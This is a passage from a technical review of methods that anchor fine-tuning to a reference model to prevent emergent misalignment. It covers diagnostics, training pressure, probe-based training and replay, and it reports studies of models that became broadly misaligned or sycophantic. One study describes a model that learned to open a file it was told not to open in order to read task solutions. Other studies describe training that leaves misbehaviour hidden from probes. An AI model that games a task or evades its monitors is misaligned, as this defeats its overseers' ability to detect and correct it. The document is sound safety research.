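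So the failed model had other directions at layer 20 that affect misalignment, though less strongly. The scores are only roughly comparable, because the removal half comes from a different misaligned model in each case. The addition half shows only that the original model responds to being pushed in that direction, so it isn't evidence about the failed model. A designer who repeats this test should report the removal half separately, because it shows what the failed model depends on.

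They then drew 100 latents from the candidates found in both the first misaligned model and the failed one, and trained again. Misalignment was consistently lower than with the original 20 latents across epochs and penalty strengths.

The result shows that covering more of layer 20 helps, but leaves open whether it matters that some of the latents came from the failure. The larger set contained many more latents from the original source as well as the new ones, and the paper's one-epoch experiments had already shown that larger sets suppress misalignment more, wherever the latents come from. For sets of equal size, the source made little difference. A set of 100 latents taken only from the first misaligned model would have been a useful control.

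Larger sets of latents tended to reduce performance on the narrow task, and combining a large set with a large λ could make training unstable. However, one set of 42 latents did better than the original 20 on both misalignment and the narrow task. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much this set reduced misalignment, ranging from 95% to 98%.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that the lower layers came to use other representations, at or below layer 20, that the fixed set of latents did not cover. The frozen run and the patching experiment are strong evidence that the signal passed through layer 20. The evidence that other latents carried it is reasonable but less direct, and nobody has checked how much of the signal lay outside the dictionary.

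Unwanted behaviour can also return through directions that training has cleared, so the designer should not assume that it has moved elsewhere. Nadaf tried to remove the persona subspace from an already misaligned model by editing its weights. The misaligned disposition survived, and in the clearest case about 97% of the signal had re-formed inside the cleared subspace.

### Would matching the whole state have held?

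Replacing the whole layer-20 state eliminated the misalignment, but this does not show that a penalty on the whole state would have prevented it. As with stitching, the failed model's later layers had trained on states that already carried the misaligned signal, so training put little pressure on them to create it themselves. Under a tight whole-state penalty, they might learn to create it.

The patching results also leave out the narrow task, covering only misalignment, incoherence and refusals on general questions, so the patched model may have lost its bad financial advice as well. Most of the bad medical advice disappeared when Sharma and Trivedi restored original states. Such a loss would be fine for someone who wants the original model back, but not for a designer who wants the new skill without the misalignment. Nadaf had the same problem when projecting out the persona subspace during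 training also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the data were meant to teach.

The missing experiment is to train for several epochs with a penalty on the whole layer-20 state, strong enough to constrain it, once with the later layers free and once with them frozen. If misalignment returned only when the later layers were free, they would be the next layers to constrain. If it returned in both runs, the penalty would have to be allowing too much deviation from the reference or covering too narrow a set of tokens or inputs.

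### A checklist

The sequence also works for other anchors, with a few additions. Tests on the finished model are the best place to start because they need no further training.

It helps to check which behaviours have returned, because a single misalignment rate is a crude measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with similar rates can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed, and that a low rate can hide a large shift in one of them. If the returning behaviour has a different profile from the original one, it may depend on a different mechanism. The test questions should also include cues from the training data, because behaviour that seems to have returned may never have gone away. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after several common remedies for emergent misalignment, models pass the standard tests but show the behaviour again when prompts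 resemble the training context.

**The designer should log the penalised quantities where the behaviour occurs.** The binding check compares the total distance on general questions with that of a run at λ = 0. Here, the comparison should be made separately for each latent or direction. For autoencoder latents, the values before the threshold are more informative than those after it.

Each patching test replaces part of the failed model's hidden state with the same part of the reference's, leaving the weights unchanged. If the replacement is made on every token, a change in the answers shows what that part contributes.

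| Replace with the reference's values | If the behaviour disappears | If it persists |
|---|---|---|
| Only the penalised directions | They still carry it; raise λ or anchor on more varied inputs | Something else can carry it |
| The whole state at the anchored layer | It passes through that layer | Later layers can produce it; anchor higher or freeze them |
| Prompt tokens only, then reply tokens only | Those tokens are needed; check that the penalty covers them | The other tokens are enough to carry it |
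| Only the part the autoencoder reconstructs | Look for further latents | The remainder can carry it; penalise the raw state |

Two controls make the table more trustworthy. Adding random noise as large as the replacement shows whether any disturbance of that size would also remove the behaviour. Testing coherence and the narrow task after each patch shows whether the patch removed only the unwanted behaviour or also damaged other things the model had learned.

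One test is to retrain the model with every weight above the anchored layer frozen. If the behaviour still returns, it must pass through the anchored layer. If it doesn't, the later layers were probably needed, though having fewer trainable weights could also have slowed its return. Repeating the run without the penalty (λ = 0), with the same layers frozen, helps to distinguish these two explanations.

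**Searching for new directions.** The designer should compare the failed model with the reference using more than the dictionary that defined the original penalty. One option is to train another autoencoder from a different random start, which finds partly different latents. Another is to subtract the reference's state from the failed model's at each token and study the difference. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth, 2026) uses this method to isolate what a LoRA adapter adds to the residual stream. Steering then shows which of the new directions the failed model depends on. For behaviour that no single direction captures, the nonlinear probes described earlier are a better starting point.

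**The next step is to widen the penalty and train again**, well past the point where the old run failed, because BLOCK-EM looked successful until the second epoch. A comparison run should add the same number of extra directions from the original source. If both runs do equally well, the added coverage helped, but the diagnosis of the route remains unconfirmed.

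## Anchoring under strong training pressure

BLOCK-EM held for one epoch of training and failed in the second. An anchor that passes a short test on mild data can fail in a longer or harsher run, so a designer needs a way to judge how much pressure a run puts on the anchor.

### What makes pressure strong

Pressure on an anchor grows with the task gain the anchor withholds, with how directly the data reward the change it opposes, with the learning rate, and with the number of steps. These factors expose different weaknesses. Take two coordinates of a hidden state, and suppose that moving either one lowers the task loss by g per unit. The penalty λd² covers only the first. If gradient descent with learning rate η could move the coordinates directly, each step would change them by

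penalised coordinate: η(g − 2λd)

unpenalised coordinate: ηg

The penalised coordinate slows down as it approaches g/(2λ) and then stays there, while the other keeps moving. With g = 1, λ = 10 and η = 0.001, they would travel this far:

| Steps | Penalised coordinate | Unpenalised coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.049 | 0.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.050 | 2.0 |

Training longer or at a higher learning rate mostly exposes gaps in what the penalty covers. Data that reward the change more directly raise g and move both coordinates further, so they also show when λ is too small. The numbers are only illustrative, because real training updates weights and g usually shrinks as the model learns.

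The designer can measure the withheld gain by subtracting an unanchored run's task loss from the anchored run's at the same step. If this gap opens early and closes later while the matching penalty stays low, the model has learned to reduce its task loss without raising the penalty. It may have learned a harmless way to do the task, or it may have re-encoded what the anchor was meant to preserve, and only a behavioural test can distinguish the two. Re-encoding happens fastest when the withheld gain is large.

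Lowering the learning rate reduces the training pressure, but the model also learns less. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that stayed better aligned on broad questions at a similar or lower training loss. An anchor should improve on this tradeoff, so a useful comparison is an unanchored run with a lower learning rate. If the anchored model is no better aligned than that run at the same task loss, the anchor has only slowed training down.

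### Behaviour that returned while the edit stayed

A few contrary examples can create enough pressure to undo an intervention. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, removed refusal from five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them on ordinary data. They found a refusal direction d by a difference of means, scaled it to length one, and changed every matrix W that writes to the residual stream to

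W′ = W − ddᵀW

This edit stops those matrices from writing anything along d, though two of the models received only a partial version, with a different strength at each layer. A second edit strengthened a direction for brief answers. Fine-tuning then adjusted all the weights, with no penalty to preserve either edit.

| Stage | Harmful requests refused | Length of brief answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 90% | 107.8 tokens |
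| After the edit | 6% | 60.7 tokens |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 68.6 tokens |
| After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | 7% | 59.4 tokens |

On average across the models, the refusal edit lost 69% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning and 2% under RLHF. SOLAR-10.7B returned to its original refusal rate, while Llama-3-8B kept 56% of the effect.

Glass and colleagues warn against comparing RLHF with supervised training, because the two used different data and settings, so the results don't establish that RLHF puts less pressure on an edit. About 0.1% of the supervised examples were refusals, which the model learned to copy word for word. The RLHF data supplied only harmful prompts, and a reward model gave low scores to harmful answers, which is a much sparser signal. The supervised runs also lasted 1,024 steps, compared with about 420 for RLHF. The brevity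 edit, which few examples contradicted, survived supervised training better on average. This fits the idea that direct reward matters, but the researchers never varied the share of refusals, so the experiment doesn't show how the effect depends on that share.

Fine-tuning restored on average only 0.4% of the weights' original strength along d across all 20 runs, and 1.0% in the supervised refusal runs. It changed the matrices 2.9 times as much along d as along random directions, but these changes were almost at right angles to the pattern that the edit had removed. Glass and colleagues conclude that the models recovered refusal through other pathways, but did not trace those pathways.

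The measurements don't rule out a simpler explanation. They compare the length of the vector dᵀW before and after training, but for an input z, the matrix writes dᵀWz along d, which also depends on how well dᵀW lines up with z. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. If the old vector was poorly aligned with the inputs and training lined the new one up closely with them, the new vector could write a signal of similar size with 1% of the old one's length. Measuring the hidden states along d on harmful prompts would show whether this happened.

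Either way, an auditor who checked only the weights would have found the edit 99% intact, even though the models had largely gone back to refusing. That recovery is good for safety, but an edit that suppresses harmful behaviour could fail in the same way.

### What happens to a probe that takes part in training

In their language-model experiments, Fel and colleagues trained against a probe's reading of the hidden state. They didn't use a matching penalty, but their results show when an internal measurement remains usable after training against it.

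The mildest pressure came from preference data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. During DPO, OLMo 3 7B becomes more sycophantic, giving in more often when a user disputes its correct answer to a factual question. A language-model judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training pairs, and filtering out suspicious pairs hardly helped. Fel and colleagues instead penalised how much the model's preference between two replies depended on a sycophancy direction. Sycophancy stayed near its pre-DPO level, and the model kept nearly all the benchmark gains. The original direction still detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.931, down from 0.981, and a newly fitted linear probe scored perfectly throughout.

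In the second experiment, the task rewarded the unwanted behaviour directly. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It could work out a solution from the prompt or read one from a file it had been told not to open. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When Fel and colleagues subtracted a probe's score for opening the file from the reward, the behaviour almost disappeared, and by the end of training the model solved 96% to 98% of the problems without opening the file. Discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

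They compared three ways of computing the score. In the first, the gradient also flowed back through the hidden states that the probe read, so training could lower the score either by making the model open the file less often or by changing its hidden states for the same text. The second blocked that gradient, so the score affected training only through the actions the model chose. In the third, a separate frozen model read the text and supplied the score.

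The third experiment used the same comparison to reduce harmful answers. The internal score was the only reward, and a KL penalty limited other changes. The table shows how well the original probe worked after training, measured by balanced accuracy for file-opening and AUROC for harmfulness. Chance is 0.5 for both.

| Experiment | Before training | Gradient through the score | No gradient | Frozen model reads | New linear probe after gradient training |
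|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the file, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmfulness, Mistral-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmfulness, Llama-3-8B | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84–0.86 |

In the harmfulness rows, the runs with a gradient used a trained probe and the runs without a gradient used a difference of means, so they differed in both the reader and the gradient. Another comparison supports the gradient as the cause, because when Fel and colleagues used the trained probe as a reward without a gradient, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. Each harmfulness setting had only one run.

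The frozen reader also produced the least harmful models. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness fell from about 0.70 to 0.01. When the gradient passed through the probe, it fell only to 0.16 on Mistral and 0.19 on Llama. But the models trained with the frozen reader answered only 80% (Mistral) and 86% (Llama) of safe prompts that sound harmful, down from 98% before training.

Longer training caused new problems. After 400 updates with the gradient flowing, the original probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones. A new linear probe still worked. Hidden states also grew so long that some tokens crossed a cut-off beyond which the penalty ignored them, so the logged penalty was misleadingly low. An anchor that clips or masks unusual tokens could have the same fault. In long runs with the frozen reader, answers turned into moralising passages or repeated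 refusals, which the reader scored as harmless.

### The case against training on internals

In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called this kind of training "the most forbidden technique", which became the best-known name for the objection to it. According to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, he was responding to an OpenAI paper on models' written reasoning. He argued that developers should use such signals only for monitoring, because training on them would leave the misbehaviour in place and make it harder to see. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a 2022 version of the objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad ones that are harder to detect.

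The post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* disagrees that internals should be off limits in training when behaviour is not, and treats the question as empirical. It names the loss of an independent test as the strongest concern. A commenter replies that the criticism of Goodfire, where Fel and colleagues work, is mainly about helping frontier companies adopt the practice, because interpretability tools have to remain a held-out test of alignment.

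Fel and colleagues' results support both sides. The original probe became unreliable when the gradient passed through it, as the critics had predicted. However, new linear probes recovered most or all of the accuracy, and blocking the gradient largely preserved the original probe's accuracy. Fitting a new probe requires labelled examples and a known concept, and an auditor searching for a problem nobody has identified has neither. The tests also used fixed texts, many of them written by the model before training, so they don't show how well a probe would detect the trained model's own misbehaviour. Fel and colleagues leave open whether the favourable results will hold for frontier models.

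A matching penalty always sends its gradient through the hidden states, but it pulls them towards a trusted model's values instead of towards a lower score. If a probe has weights p and the hidden state moves by δ, the probe's reading changes by p·δ, which is at most ‖p‖‖δ‖ in magnitude. A tight match therefore guarantees nearly the same reading on the matched inputs, whatever the layers above have learned to do. The old probe keeps working at the anchored layer, but its reading gives an auditor almost no information beyond the size of the penalty, which the designer already knows. An independent check has to use unmatched layers, new inputs or behaviour.

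### Adding an output penalty on chosen inputs

The gradient of a KL penalty reaches every layer, including the output matrix, so the penalty constrains the upper layers that hidden-state matching leaves free. When Kaczér and colleagues applied a KL penalty to the training text, it suppressed the narrow task as well as the misalignment. Applying the penalty to other text avoids much of this interference with the task.

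In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Anna and Ed fine-tuned models on bad medical advice while a KL penalty preserved their behaviour in other domains. The models learned to give bad medical advice but still answered general questions normally. This worked with LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, and with a single trained steering vector. Training can therefore produce a narrow change, although ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't.

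Anna and Ed found that training favors the general solution, in which the model becomes misaligned everywhere, because it fits the medical training data better than the narrow solution, even when both change the model by the same amount. The general solution is also more robust to small perturbations. The KL penalty therefore prevents a real improvement on the task throughout training. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrowly misaligned models became generally misaligned. A designer can't use an anchor early on to steer the model into a safe solution and then assume that it will stay there once the anchor is removed.

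The penalty protects behaviour only on inputs similar to the chosen ones. A designer who applies it to general questions still has to check the model's behaviour on requests that resemble the training data, where misalignment can persist unnoticed. The penalty also requires the reference's outputs for every chosen input, either stored in advance or computed during training.

### Anchoring on random tokens

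Choosing inputs is hard when nobody knows which behaviour training will damage. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, tried anchors with no content at all, made of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. They run the frozen reference once on 1,280 such sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, and store a summary of its predictions. If the model gives token v the probability p(v), and e(v) is that token's embedding with d coordinates, the summary is the average embedding

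μ = (1/√d) Σᵥ p(v) e(v)

During training, the penalty at each position is

w‖μ − μ*‖²

where μ* is the stored value from the reference. The weight w is largest where the reference is choosing between a few plausible tokens. Because similar tokens have similar embeddings, swapping one word for a near-synonym costs little, whereas a KL penalty treats all tokens as unrelated.

They tested this by using reinforcement learning to train three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a family of models that process images and text, on three tasks. Average scores on other benchmarks hid severe losses on individual ones. After training on questions from medical books, the smallest model lost 67% of its score on a counting benchmark. With random-token anchors, its worst loss on any benchmark was 0.3%. Across all nine combinations of task and size, the worst loss with these anchors was between 0.1% and 9.1%. Every other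 method tested on all nine lost at least 36% on some benchmark.

Random tokens even worked better as anchors than real examples. On the navigation task with the smallest model, the worst loss was 14.1% with real examples and 3.5% with random tokens. On six other benchmarks, the figures were 29.9% and 7.4%. However, 320 real examples gave nearly their full benefit, while random sequences needed about 640 to catch up. Most settings had a single run, though three runs on the navigation task led to the same conclusions.

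In theory, the method should fail when training changes the weights in a way that affects some other skill much more than it affects the anchors. If the anchor loss is ε, the drift in that skill is at most κε to second order. Here κ is the largest ratio of the skill's sensitivity to the anchors' sensitivity over the directions in which training moves the weights. If one of those directions affects refusals 50 times as much as it affects the anchors, κ is at least 50, and an anchor loss of 0.01 permits a drift of 0.5. If the anchors don't respond to that direction at all, κ is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the drift.

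Random anchors limit accidental damage to unrelated skills, but Kumar and colleagues prove that protecting skills close to the target task requires anchors with real content. They tested only capabilities, and state that preventing forgetting is different from safety alignment. Random anchors look promising for training on harmless mathematics data that happens to weaken refusals. They are poorly suited to training on bad medical advice, because that data directly rewards the change the anchor is supposed to prevent.

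The method made each training step about 11% slower, compared with 37% for a standard KL penalty in the same setup. The same random sequences could also serve as extra inputs for a hidden-state penalty, which would address its input gap with a similar slowdown. That combination needs its own test, since random text may produce hidden states unlike those from real conversations. Some evidence suggests that training affects different inputs in similar ways. In the study of learning schedules, Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted hidden states in similar directions for training and evaluation prompts.

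### Replaying earlier data

Replay mixes examples from the earlier safety training into the new data. Alssum and colleagues found that DER, their replay method with stored output scores, withstood much more direct pressure than their hidden-state anchor. The table gives compliance with harmful requests as the harmful share of the mathematics data rises:

| Harmful share of the data | No anchor | Last hidden state | Replay with stored scores |
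|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.7% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 3.5% |
| 30% | 84.8% | 59.9% | 4.8% |

As in the earlier comparison, replay has the advantage of separate safety prompts, which supply the harmful prompts that the user's data lack. The hidden-state anchor also matched the two models on the harmful training examples themselves. Replay has a second advantage because it constrains outputs, which depend on every layer. A fairer test would match hidden states on the same stored prompts that replay uses.

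Storing scores along with the text seems to help more than replaying the text alone. When a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, compliance was 5.8% with a method that simply mixes in safety examples and 2.3% with DER. On code, the figures were 7.2% and 1.7%. The stored set can be small, since compliance was 3.5% with 50 examples and 2.3% with 250.

The main drawback of replay is excessive refusal. After the same mathematics training, the replay model refused 14.4% of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 3.0% for the hidden-state anchor and 1.3% with no anchor. The replay store should therefore include such safe prompts with the reference's helpful answers, and the designer should test refusals on both harmful prompts and safe prompts that resemble them.

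Replay can also look more effective than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, but the effect came largely from differences in response length. Once the lengths matched, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Replayed responses should therefore be about as long as those in the new training data, at least in a control run.

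| Addition | Gap it helps to close | What stays open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on chosen inputs | Upper layers and unpenalised directions, on those inputs | Behaviour on other inputs | Reference outputs, and conflict where the inputs overlap with the task |
| Random-token anchors | Input coverage for unrelated skills | Behaviour the data directly reward | About 11% more time per step |
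| Replay with stored scores | Missing safety prompts and upper layers | Kinds of request absent from the store | Stored safety data and more refusals of safe prompts |

### A decision procedure

1. **Measure the pressure first.** Extend the λ = 0 run from the binding check to at least twice the planned number of steps, and record when unwanted behaviour appears. Repeat with a known share of harmful examples mixed in, such as 10% and 20%. These runs set the conditions that the anchored model has to withstand.

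2. **Remove direct rewards for the behaviour where possible.** Deleting harmful examples reduces the pressure on every route at once, so it should come before a larger λ. It won't always be enough, as the sycophancy data showed, because the signal may be spread across examples that each look harmless.

3. **Match the additions to the pressure that remains.** For harmless data, start with hidden-state matching on prompt tokens at several depths, and add random-token anchors if unrelated skills decline. If users supply the data, add replay with stored scores on a few hundred safety prompts. If the task itself requires the model to learn something harmful in a narrow domain, keep a KL penalty on general questions for the whole run. Add one component at a time, and compare each version with an unanchored run at a lower learning rate.

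4. **Hold out two sets of behavioural tests.** Use one to choose λ and the other components, and open the second only for the final model. Fel and colleagues point out that adjusting settings in response to observed failures is itself an indirect form of training pressure. Keep some labelled texts for fitting new probes as well, and use them at layers and on inputs that the penalty doesn't cover.

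5. **Report the worst category of behaviour as well as the average**, and use enough questions. If none of 300 independent answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be about 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). With several answers to the same question, the effective sample is smaller.

6. **Stop when the first behavioural test starts to decline**, even if the matching penalty is flat and the task loss is still falling. Choose a checkpoint from well before that point. If no checkpoint has learned enough of the task by then, the anchor needs different coverage or the data need more cleaning.

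7. **Retrain from the frozen reference after a failure.** A short round of corrective training on the failed model may only hide the problem, and a new penalty that took the failed model as its reference would preserve the fault. Widen what the penalty covers before retraining.

8. **Test again after any later fine-tuning.** Keep the anchor on during that training if possible, since the narrowly misaligned medical models lost their good behaviour elsewhere once the penalty was gone. Someone who fine-tunes a released model without the anchor should assume that none of the earlier test results still apply.
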